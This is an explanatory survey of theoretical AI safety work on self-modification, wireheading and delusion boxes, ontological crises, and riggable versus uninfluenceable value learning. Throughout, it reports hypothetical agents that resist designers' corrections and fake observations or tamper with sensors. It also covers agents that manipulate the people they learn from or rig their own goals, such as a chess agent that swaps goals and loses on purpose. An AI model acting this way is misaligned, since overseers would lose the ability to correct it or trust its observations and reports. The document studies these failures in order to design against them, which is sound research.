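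Both designs face **time-inconsistency**, meaning that an agent's preferred plan changes over time. An agent that always uses its latest reward function may carry rocks into the goal area and later carry them out again to make room for diamonds. The realistic agent foresees this and protects its reward function to prevent it, while the agent that ignores goal changes doesn't take it into account.

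### What the guarantees assume

These results depend on assumptions that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues think designers could easily miss. The realistic agent has no reason to change its reward function only if that function is private, uninformative and state-based.

A reward function is **private** if it cannot directly affect anything outside the agent. It is not private if others can inspect the agent's goals. Suppose another robot will help move rocks only if it can see that its partner values fair shares. A realistic rock gatherer might then adopt that value, because it predicts that doing so will lead to more rocks, which score higher under its present function.

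The function is **uninformative** if the agent can learn nothing from it about how the environment will respond to its actions. This condition fails if, for example, the agent can learn something useful from how the user reacts to a change in the function. The agent may then change the function to see what the user does.

The function is **state-based** if the reward it assigns depends on the state and not on which reward function the agent has at that time. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 5 for every step at which d is +1, whatever is in the goal area. Changing d to +1 then earns reward under the agent's present function, so a realistic agent has a reason to change it.

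An agent that ignores goal changes doesn't need the reward function to be uninformative, because it plans as if it will never observe a later one. But it still needs the function to be private and state-based.

The 2016 theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that this line of work leaves open how well an agent will generalise after modifying itself. An agent that learns from data might approve a change because it raises the score on a validation test. If a series of such changes greatly widens the range of models the agent can adopt, the available data may no longer be enough to identify a good one. The agent would then predict the effects of its modifications badly, even though it judged them by the right utility function.

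### Protecting the wrong function

The main objection, which Everitt, Filan and colleagues raise themselves, is that a realistic agent will protect its present utility function even if that function is wrong, and will resist if its designers try to correct it.

A value learner with this design may also turn itself into an agent that no longer learns, for much the same reason that the naive agent in Cake or Death stayed silent. A realistic agent may stop exploring too. Designers often make agents try apparently inferior actions so that the agents don't get stuck with a wrong model of their environment. These actions tend to lower expected utility as the agent currently calculates it, so the agent has a reason to stop taking them.

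Everitt and Hutter illustrate the objection with a version of the gridworld in which an expert and a fool chase the agent to give it feedback. The expert gives correct feedback, while the fool approves of everything. A realistic agent runs from both to keep its present utility function. If the expert catches it and changes its function, it then runs only from the fool. If the fool catches it first, it runs only from the expert. In each case the agent protects its current function regardless of how it got it.

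Writers on current systems have similar concerns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent may treat the people who specify and enforce its goals as part of the environment to shape. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent that can change how it learns and which modifications it accepts could keep performing well in the short term while becoming harder to correct, until feedback becomes ineffective.

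The usual reply is to make the agent ignore future changes to its goals, as the diamond-gathering agent does. Orseau and Armstrong used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that people can safely interrupt. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, precisely distinguish two kinds of agent. One predicts what will happen if it adopts a policy now, allowing for later changes to that policy. The other predicts what would happen if the policy stayed in force forever. The second agent counts no loss from a correction, because its calculation leaves out the correction's effect on its later behaviour.

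The drawback is that the agent doesn't try to keep correction possible. Everitt and Hutter call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to prevent its user from updating its objective. A strongly corrigible agent must also have an incentive to maintain the user's ability to make updates, for example by repairing a broken communication channel, and must avoid changes that are hard to reverse and that the user might later object to. An agent that ignores goal changes meets only the weak condition. It won't resist a correction, but it may accidentally cut off the user's feedback.

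A designer could add a penalty for such accidents. In the gridworld, a negative reward for stepping on the tiles for d and r would keep the agent off them. Everitt and Hutter say it is an open question whether designers can specify such penalties reliably in more complex environments. For agents that learn their reward function from feedback, they advise prioritising reward model training over policy training, so that the model always gives a low score to plans that would take control away from the user. But this means the reward model has to recognise such plans before the agent carries one out.

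Ignoring goal changes also leaves the quality of the feedback to chance. When the expert and the fool stay in fixed places, the agent may wander until it meets one of them. It usually ends up with the right goal, but only because the grid makes it more likely to meet the expert first.

Designers may choose between these two kinds of agent without realising it when they choose a learning algorithm. SARSA, a common algorithm, estimates the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, while Q-learning, another common one, assumes that the agent will next take the action that currently looks best. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA naturally take goal changes into account and that Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

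Neither kind of agent can tell a legitimate correction from a harmful change by following its rule. The realistic agent resists any change that lowers its present score, legitimate or not, while the other kind has no reason to prevent either. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists making this distinction among the requirements for systems that repeatedly improve themselves. It argues that evaluators must separate authorised changes in human goals from unauthorised drift, and that they need standards of behaviour they can test independently of the rule being revised.

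Everitt and Hutter point to a more flexible version of this idea, in which the agent holds fixed its current method of learning a reward function instead of the function itself. It can then expect new evidence to change its goal without counting the change as a loss, and it has no incentive to tamper with that method. But if the agent learns by accepting whatever people say, it can still gain by manipulating them. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, makes a related distinction between an easy problem, which observation-utility agents solve, and a hard one, which remains when designers cannot write down the values they want the agent to have.

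## Utility over histories or over a modelled world

An agent that protects its utility function and applies it faithfully to every imagined future can still gain by faking what it sees. Whether it gains depends on what the function takes as input. Researchers usually test this with the delusion box.

### Four agents and a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau place the box between an agent and its environment. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action and a program for the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan the same way but have different goals.

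The reinforcement-learning agent's utility is its latest reward, which lies between 0 and 1, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p per step, and not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1 / (2 − r), which is about 0.67 when r is 0.5.

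The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and the score halves with each step of delay. If two faked observations are enough to show success and real success takes five steps, the box is worth p × 1/4 and honest work is worth 1/32, so the agent uses the box whenever p exceeds 1/8.

The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it makes the box produce something easy to predict, such as an endless string of zeros.

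Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone most of the time. Its utility rises as its observations rule out more of the environments it thought possible. The box returns only what the agent has programmed it to return, so the agent learns little from it and can't observe its surroundings while the box runs. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for general AI. Hibbard replies that its goal is very specialised, and that designers need a remedy that works for other goals too.

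The goal-seeking agent shows why it is not enough for an agent to run its own utility function. It is an observation-utility agent that receives no reward signal and has no need to change its function, but the function scores only observations, so faked ones score as well as real ones. Ring and Orseau note that requiring a proof before any rewrite, as Schmidhuber does, would not stop an agent from using the box. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, raises the same problem for a universal agent that can optimise only over its inputs.

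A delusion box also changes the agent's other incentives. If the environment can rewrite the agent's code, a reinforcement-learning agent with a box becomes a survival agent, because the box already gives it all the reward it can get. The goal-seeking agent faces a conflict, because it has to replace its observations with fake ones and so cannot watch for danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. They present these results as arguments, not full proofs.

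### Computing utility from a model

Hibbard starts from how people deal with misleading observations. Someone watching a film uses what they see to update a model of a make-believe world, not their model of the real one. Hibbard's **model-based utility functions** use three steps to create a similar separation between what an artificial agent sees and what it values.

The agent begins by inferring a model from its history h. It picks the program q with the highest value of

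P(h | q) × ρ(q),

where P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions, and ρ(q) is a starting probability that halves with each extra bit of program length. For example, suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that produces 1 with probability 0.8 gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A fair coin gives it 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its starting probability is twice as high, so the agent adopts the coin model until it has more data.

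Next, the agent applies its utility function to the internal states of the model. The designer supplies a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for something in the model that matches it. The agent has no model at the start, so Hibbard first gives it a separate training goal that makes it learn one, then switches it to the real goal.

Finally, the agent averages over what it doesn't know. Many sequences of internal states z may fit the same history, so the utility of a history is

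u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where u_q(h, z) is the score if the model's internal states were z.

One of Hibbard's two examples works like a lamp that is on or off. The lamp keeps its state for four steps and then takes a new state at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the lamp's next state. A camera shows the lamp, but the agent can override the picture. During training, it overrides the picture for a step or two and finds that the old picture returns when it stops. Something other than the picture must have stored the lamp's state, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the lamp.

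If the agent leaves the camera alone, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it keeps overriding the picture, it can only guess at random, for an average of 0.5, so it doesn't use the override. With a utility function that compared each guess with the picture, the agent would use the override, because it could make the picture match every guess.

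| What the function compares with the guess | Camera left alone | Picture overridden |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent keeps the camera clear because it needs the information. Hibbard acknowledges that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer value observing more highly. Even with the lamp, the agent needs to look only once after each change, and it loses nothing by faking the picture in between. Model-based utility removes the gain from faking the picture, but it gives the agent a reason to keep watching only where watching improves its predictions.

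### The condition for ignoring the box

Hibbard showed by example that his agents decline the box. Everitt and Hutter turned the argument into a short theorem, which they call "no direct wireheading". They divide each state of the world into the condition of the agent's sensors and everything else, which they call the inner state. The theorem requires that the utility function ignore the sensors, so that two states get the same score if they differ only in how the sensors distort things. The expected utility of an action a is then

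V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) × u(s),

where s ranges over inner states only. The sensors have dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by distorting them.

Everitt and Hutter show that the theorem fails without this condition. The reward sensor's reading is also a function of the state of the world, and it is highest when the sensor is stuck at its maximum. Scoring states instead of observations therefore doesn't by itself rule out wireheading. For example, a chess agent has an incentive to tamper with the display that reports the result if its utility function scores that display, but not if it scores the position on the board.

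A value learner considers many utility functions, and no reward it observes can be evidence against the function "whatever the sensor shows". That function agrees with every reward the agent will ever observe, honest or faked. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its starting probability may be too low to matter.

They also prove an approximate version. If distorting the sensors never changes the utility of a state by more than a small amount ε, the agent can gain at most ε by doing so. With an ε of 0.1, Ruth's robot would not give up a mopped floor worth 7 to tape a photograph over its lens. One way to get a small ε is to score every small patch of the world separately and add up the scores, since a delusion box would affect only a few patches. This suits a user who cares about all parts of the world roughly equally, provided the agent's internal picture is laid out like the world.

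### Rewarding histories and rewarding beliefs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues apply both choices of input to reinforcement learning. In another version of their gridworld, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. When it steps on a special tile, it tapes a picture of a diamond over part of its lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four parts of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

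A **history-based reward** depends on everything the agent has done and observed, so it can reflect the visit to the special tile. In this gridworld, the designer could reward the agent only if it steps up once, walks right and then stops, which pushes the real diamond into place. As already mentioned, though, a designer who knows the right steps could program them directly. A history-based reward also doesn't protect the reward function from being replaced. If the agent installs a new function, the old one no longer determines its reward, so Everitt, Hutter and colleagues recommend combining history-based rewards with planning by the present function.

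A **belief-based reward**, an idea from Hibbard, depends on the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that it uses to predict its next observation. Trying to add a fifth fake picture clears the agent's lens, so the real positions of the diamonds can affect what it sees later. A model trained to predict observations therefore has to track the real diamonds, and the designer can reward the agent for those.

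But the reward function then takes as input numbers whose meaning depends on the model. Suppose the belief state (0.9, 0.1) means that the diamond is probably in the goal area. After further training, the model might list the same two possibilities in the opposite order and represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent changes to its model, even useful ones, or ensure that the reward function changes to match.

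An agent that plans as if its present model will stay in use has no incentive to influence later models. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show this for a fixed reward function and a model that affects the outside world only through the agent's actions. The design still fails if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs incorrectly, because the agent can then gain by reaching a belief state that the function wrongly scores as success.

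### Every policy maximises something

Histories contain enough detail that a utility function over them can describe any behaviour. For any policy π, let u(h) be 1 if every action in h is the one π would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

For any policy π, a utility function can assign 1, the maximum, to every history in which the agent follows π, so every policy maximises some utility function over histories. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the same point with a creature that only twitches, which maximises expected utility for a suitable function. The claim that a history-based reward can always encourage the right policy relies on the same construction.

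We therefore can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises a utility function over histories. It could mop the floor, tape over its lens or take over the building. Choosing histories as the input also doesn't by itself make the agent any safer, because the available functions include every bad one.

To compute this u, you first have to work out what π would do. The function then labels that action with a 1, so it plays no part in choosing the action and doesn't help an observer predict it. By contrast, someone could use a function that scores clean floors to predict what the robot will do in a kitchen it has never entered. The construction therefore doesn't show that all agents are equally goal-directed, or that utility functions are useless for describing them.

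The result also depends on what the utility function takes as input. *A simple toy coherence theorem* considers utility functions that score only the final state, in a setting where the agent can move from any state to any other at every step. A policy of always staying put is optimal from a given starting state only if no other state is better, so it is optimal from every starting state only if all states have the same value. In this setting, the claim that an agent maximises a non-constant utility function over final states does rule out some behaviour.

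### Histories that end early

A designer who scores histories must also decide how to score a history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter examine this question for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can approximate in a certain way, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers use it to study what a very capable agent would do.

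Heinisch proposed replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function over histories, and thought this safer but harder, since the designer has to specify the function in advance. Wyeth and Hutter work out the mathematics for a broad class of such functions, which they require to be continuous. Roughly, this means that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Whichever step the agent chooses, pressing one step later would be worth more.

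Early endings arise because some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance. When a program may stop, the probabilities it gives to the possible next observations add up to less than 1. They might be 0.3 and 0.2, leaving 0.5 unassigned.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 0.5 as the agent's chance of death, which it equates with the chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. With a general utility function, the designer would have to assign a value to each history that ends.

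Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. On this view, the program has merely stopped making predictions, and the history may continue in any way. They calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, a form of averaging for incomplete probabilities. Here it gives each history that breaks off the value of its worst possible continuation.

The choice can reverse which action an agent prefers. In one of their examples, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2^t. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If an ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1.

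If an ending means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because this environment has no lower reward. The agent therefore expects the value of 1 it would get from playing safe, plus an extra reward of 1 at each step it survives, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Always taking action 2 is now worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for non-negative rewards the two interpretations agree if 0 is among the possible rewards, since the worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 at every step.

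Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. Martin and his co-authors found that agents with negative rewards can be suicidal, because an agent that expects −1 at every step would rather die and get 0. An agent that assumes the worst continuation doesn't expect to escape the negative rewards by dying.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They also acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. One technical advantage of their method is that, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the resulting values ever more closely from below. This is not always possible if endings are treated as death.

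Neither interpretation covers every danger to a real agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. If AIXI stops running early, its observations end, but it has no way to represent a future in which it keeps running with altered code.

### Models chosen for prediction

Scoring a modelled world avoids some of these difficulties, but it makes the agent's values depend on how it chooses its model. In Hibbard's method, the agent picks the program that best combines accurate predictions with brevity. The utility function doesn't affect this choice, so the model may leave out something the user cares about if it doesn't improve the predictions.

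Suppose Ruth cares about dirt under the fridge, which the robot's camera never shows. One model tracks this dirt. Another leaves out the space under the fridge and is three bits shorter. Both predict the camera's pictures equally well, so the shorter one is eight times as probable and the robot adopts it. Sweeping dirt under the fridge then looks as good to the robot as removing it, even though its predictions are excellent and it hasn't deceived itself with a delusion box.

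The problem is worse if the real environment is too complex for the agent to simulate. All its models are then approximations that the agent selected for predicting observations, and a model that predicts observations almost correctly can still give a large error in utility.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that his approach needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will have simpler and more serious failures. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair. This is a fair reply for errors that show up in the agent's observations, but it doesn't help with the fridge example, because the robot may never observe anything that exposes the error.

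Everitt, Hutter and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which the designer gives reward only when the history makes it clear that the agent has done the task. This gives the agent a reason to produce the evidence, so Ruth's robot would have to move the fridge and look. The remedy works for facts that the robot can check before it shuts down, but not for whether Ruth later slips on the wet floor.

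### Goals whose concepts disappear

Even an accurate new model can leave an agent's goal undefined if the goal was written in terms of the old one. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an agent's model of what exists its **ontology**. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the goal no longer determines which states are good. The agent then faces an **ontological crisis** and has to translate its goal into the new model before it can plan.

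A utility function defined only over observations would avoid the ontological crisis, since the agent's sensors stay the same when its model of physics changes. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent may manipulate any signal that stands in for those changes.

He proposes translating states instead. Suppose U scores states in the old model, and a map φ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then score a new state by the average of U over that distribution. To find φ, a program also looks for a map in the other direction, and adjusts both maps until each model can be used to predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible.

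De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs with random starting points matched the new corridor's ends with the old one's, and the new middle cell about equally with the old second and third cells.

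| Old cell | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end of the new corridor therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as desired. The method should also work when a model lists the same beliefs in a different order, because de Blanc requires the map to depend on the models' structure, not their labels.

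He calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. The search can also settle on a poor map, so he ran it several times. The method does not readily extend to the agent that has discovered quantum physics.

The corridor is also an easy case because the agent can recognise the right end. If the goal had been the third cell of four, the same map would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, and the agent would stand in the fourth. Whether that is correct depends on whether the designer wanted the agent one step from the right end or two steps from the left. Neither model of the corridor contains the designer's reason. Hibbard later proposed a design that consults modelled humans about outcomes, which would give the agent a possible source of information about such reasons.

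## Treating answers as evidence about something the agent cannot change

An agent's model of the world doesn't contain its designer's reasons, so an agent that needs those reasons has to get them from people. Asking is safest if the answer was settled beforehand, because the agent can then discover it but not change it.

The commenter on *Cake, or death!* who thought the problem goes away took a world to mean a full specification of the laws of physics and the current state of the universe. A world in this sense is an environment, so it determines what the programmer would say if asked, even if nobody asks. The designer could make cake the correct goal in every environment where the programmer would honestly say "cake". An agent that foresees this answer would then already be certain that cake is correct, so it would gain nothing by not asking.

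The commenter called this way of thinking "Cartesian" because, like AIXI, it places the agent's decision-making outside the world the agent reasons about. Treating answers as facts about the environment requires the same sharp line between what the agent does and how everything else would respond.

### Defining the three properties

Armstrong and colleagues turn the idea into precise definitions. They describe a learning process as a rule ρ that takes a complete history h and gives a probability P(u | h, ρ) to each utility function u. (They call u a reward function, but it scores whole histories.)

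A process is **uninfluenceable** if some other rule η, which assigns utility functions to environments, gives the same results. For every u and h,

P(u | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(u | μ, η) × P(μ | h),

where μ ranges over the possible environments. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

A process is **unriggable** if the agent's policy π makes no difference to the average utility function it expects to learn. That average is

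Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_u P(u | h, ρ) × u.

The inner sum blends the functions, so an even chance of two goals gives half of each. The average must be the same for every policy, both at the start and after any partial history. Otherwise, the process is **riggable**. This condition is close to conservation of expected ethics, but it applies to the average function rather than to each function's probability.

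Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. If we substitute the formula for P(u | h, ρ) into the average, the policy affects the result only through the average of P(μ | h) over histories. By conservation of expected evidence, that average is P(μ) under every policy, so the result does not depend on the policy.

### One child with three sets of beliefs

The reverse is not true, as the example of the child seeking career advice shows. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever career that parent names. The same rule is classified differently depending on what the child believes about the parents.

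| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

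If the parents agree, η is easy to write down. Banking is correct in the environment where both would say "banker", and medicine is correct where both would say "doctor". If the child knows that the parents disagree, it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

If all four combinations are equally likely, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career. The child can't change those odds by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that it is still influenceable.

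Suppose some η gives the same results as the child's rule. If the mother says "banker", two environments remain equally likely: one where the father would also say "banker" and one where he would say "doctor". The child is certain that banking is correct, so the average weight on banking across these two environments must be 1. No weight can exceed 1, so banking must have a weight of 1 in both, including the one where the father would say "doctor".

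Suppose the child asks the father instead, and he says "doctor". This answer also leaves two environments equally likely, and one of them is again the one where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child is certain that medicine is correct, so by the same reasoning medicine must have a weight of 1 there. Banking and medicine can't both have a weight of 1 in the same environment, so no such η exists.

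The child can still pick a parent for reasons unrelated to who is right. In a gridworld version, for example, it asks whichever parent is closer. The process can also become riggable if the child overhears enough to predict both answers. An uninfluenceable process doesn't have this weakness, because extra information only changes how likely each environment is.

### The chess player that loses on purpose

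Armstrong and colleagues give a more striking example of an unriggable process that an agent can manipulate. A coin flip decides which side an agent will play in a game of chess. On heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win. On tails, it plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals without changing which side it will play.

With or without the swap, the agent has an even chance of ending up with each goal, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent achieves its goal by losing. Suppose it would win 60% of the games it tried to win and lose 99% of those it tried to lose. Swapping raises its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.99, so it swaps and then loses on purpose.

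The process is influenceable because the coin flip alone doesn't determine the goal. If the coin lands heads, the goal is a win for white without the swap and a win for black with it. Armstrong's conditional law from 2015 would rule this out because, given heads, the swap changes the weight on "white should win" from 1 to 0, even though the overall weight stays at 1/2.

### When unriggable learning becomes uninfluenceable

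Despite these examples, Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average utility function after every complete history, if we can enlarge the set of environments. Enlarging the set does not change the probability of each observation after each action.

For the child with four equally likely combinations, the existing environments are enough, but the goals have to change. The table shows the new goals and what each is worth if, as before, banking is worth 10 and medicine 1.

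| What the parents would say | Goal in that environment | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor | 14.5 |
| One of each | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor | 5.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker | −3.5 |

If the child hears "banker" from either parent, the other parent is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the child averages the goals in the top two rows. That average is the banker function, worth (14.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 10. If the child hears "doctor", the average of the bottom two rows is the doctor function, worth (5.5 − 3.5) / 2 = 1. The child therefore behaves as it did before, although the environment now fixes its goal.

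The theorem gives a designer only limited reassurance, because the two processes have the same optimal behaviour, so replacing one with the other doesn't fix any misbehaviour. In the chess example, the construction enlarges the set of environments by treating the flip after a swap and the flip without a swap as two separate coins, which may land differently, but the agent still swaps and loses. A designer therefore also has to check that the environments describe real facts and that the goals are ones people would recognise, unlike 1.5 parts banking minus half a part medicine, which no parent recommended.

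A learning process can also be uninfluenceable and still give the robot the wrong goal. If a robot learns what Ruth wants and then does the opposite, its goal depends only on the environment. The same is true if it never learns anything.

### Choosing what every goal rates as worse

Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. Suppose the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is correct.

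| | Score if banking is the goal | Score if medicine is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But the child will adopt banking if it asks the mother and medicine if it asks the father, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means following a policy whose best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other policy, according to every utility function the agent might learn.

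They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows its best policy. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its utility functions would make the agent do so. A relabelling replaces each function with another and preserves mixtures, so a half-and-half blend of two functions becomes a half-and-half blend of their replacements.

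The proof constructs a relabelling. In the original version of the example, without the penalty, it replaces the banker function with one that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the doctor function with one that gives −1 for asking the mother and 0 for asking the father. The child gets 1 if it asks the mother, because it then learns the first new function, and 0 if it asks the father, because it then learns the second. It therefore asks the mother, although both new functions rate asking the father one point higher. The same method works whenever two actions lead to different average functions.

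The theorem doesn't imply that every riggable agent will sacrifice reward. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses nothing by asking the mother. But whether a riggable agent makes the sacrifice depends partly on what its possible goals reward, so a designer can't rule it out by examining the learning rule alone.

### Learning a person's goal directly

The most direct way to make learning uninfluenceable is to treat the person's goal as a hidden fact and let the robot try to achieve it from the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) does this in its formal version of the assistance game. The game begins with a randomly drawn state of the world and a randomly drawn number θ that describes what the person wants. The person and the robot both know how likely each value of θ was, but only the person sees the actual value, and neither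 can change it. At each step, both see the current state, choose an action and receive the same reward, which depends on θ.

The robot doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If it sees someone making coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is an optimal pair of policies in which both players' actions depend on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ. (The person's actions also depend on θ itself.)

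The person has an incentive to teach the robot. In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that assumes people act as if they were alone would conclude only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This loses 0.04 on the person's items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

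These games are hard to solve because, in the original method, the number of options the planner must consider at each step grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that reduces the complexity by an exponential factor and still finds the optimal solution. The method also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational.

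Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. They prove that, under three assumptions, the agent can have no reason to influence what people tell it except to make the information reveal more about their goal. These assumptions resemble the ones Everitt and colleagues use for agents that plan with their current reward function.

- People's answers must have no direct effect on the rest of the world. If Ruth's housemate leaves whenever she says "mop", a robot that works faster in an empty kitchen has a reason to get her to say it.
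- The person's goal must not affect how the world responds to the robot. If Ruth's taste for a clean floor also determines where she will walk, the robot may want her answer in order to predict her movements.
- The reward must not depend on the answers themselves. If Ruth's goal gives points for her saying she is pleased, the robot gains by getting her to say so.

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user's updates visits the user as soon as possible, then pursues the right goal. If the designers add a source that the learner knows is untrustworthy, the learner ignores that source when estimating the goal. It can also plan for several possible goals at once, which may make it more careful about side effects than an agent that considers only its present goal.

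Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let both players see the state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) considers games in which the players may see only part of it. It defines an assistant's action as interfering with observation if a different action would have given the person a more informative signal. An assistant in such a game can't change the person's goal, but it may still affect what the person knows when choosing an answer.

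### Predicting an answer and interpreting it

A direct learner's incentive to force an answer depends on how it interprets forced answers. Suppose a delivery robot thinks its customer is equally likely to want home or office delivery. An honest answer is correct 90% of the time, so after hearing "home" the robot should be 90% confident in home delivery. But if it forces the customer to say "home", the customer would say it whichever they wanted, so the answer carries no information and the robot's confidence should stay at 50%.

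The danger comes from combining the two calculations. A robot that is certain it can force the answer "home", but would still interpret that answer as honest, expects its confidence in "home" to rise from 50% to 90%, so its learning process is riggable. Using a single set of probabilities both to predict answers and to interpret them prevents this, because the robot's expected confidence then equals its present confidence. The problem can arise when the robot learns to predict people from experience but interprets their answers using a separate rule from its designer.

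Everitt and Hutter build their value reinforcement learner around this distinction. One set of probabilities, B, predicts which state s an action a will lead to and which reward r the agent will observe there. The other, C, interprets the reward as evidence about the utility function. An action is worth

V(a) = Σ_{s,r,u} B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s).

As described earlier, the agent may take an action only if B and C predict the same rewards in every state the action might lead to. By Bayes's rule, C(u | s, r) equals C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s). If B(r | s) equals C(r | s), the two cancel, and summing over all rewards leaves just C(u). The value of a permitted action is therefore

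V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with it.

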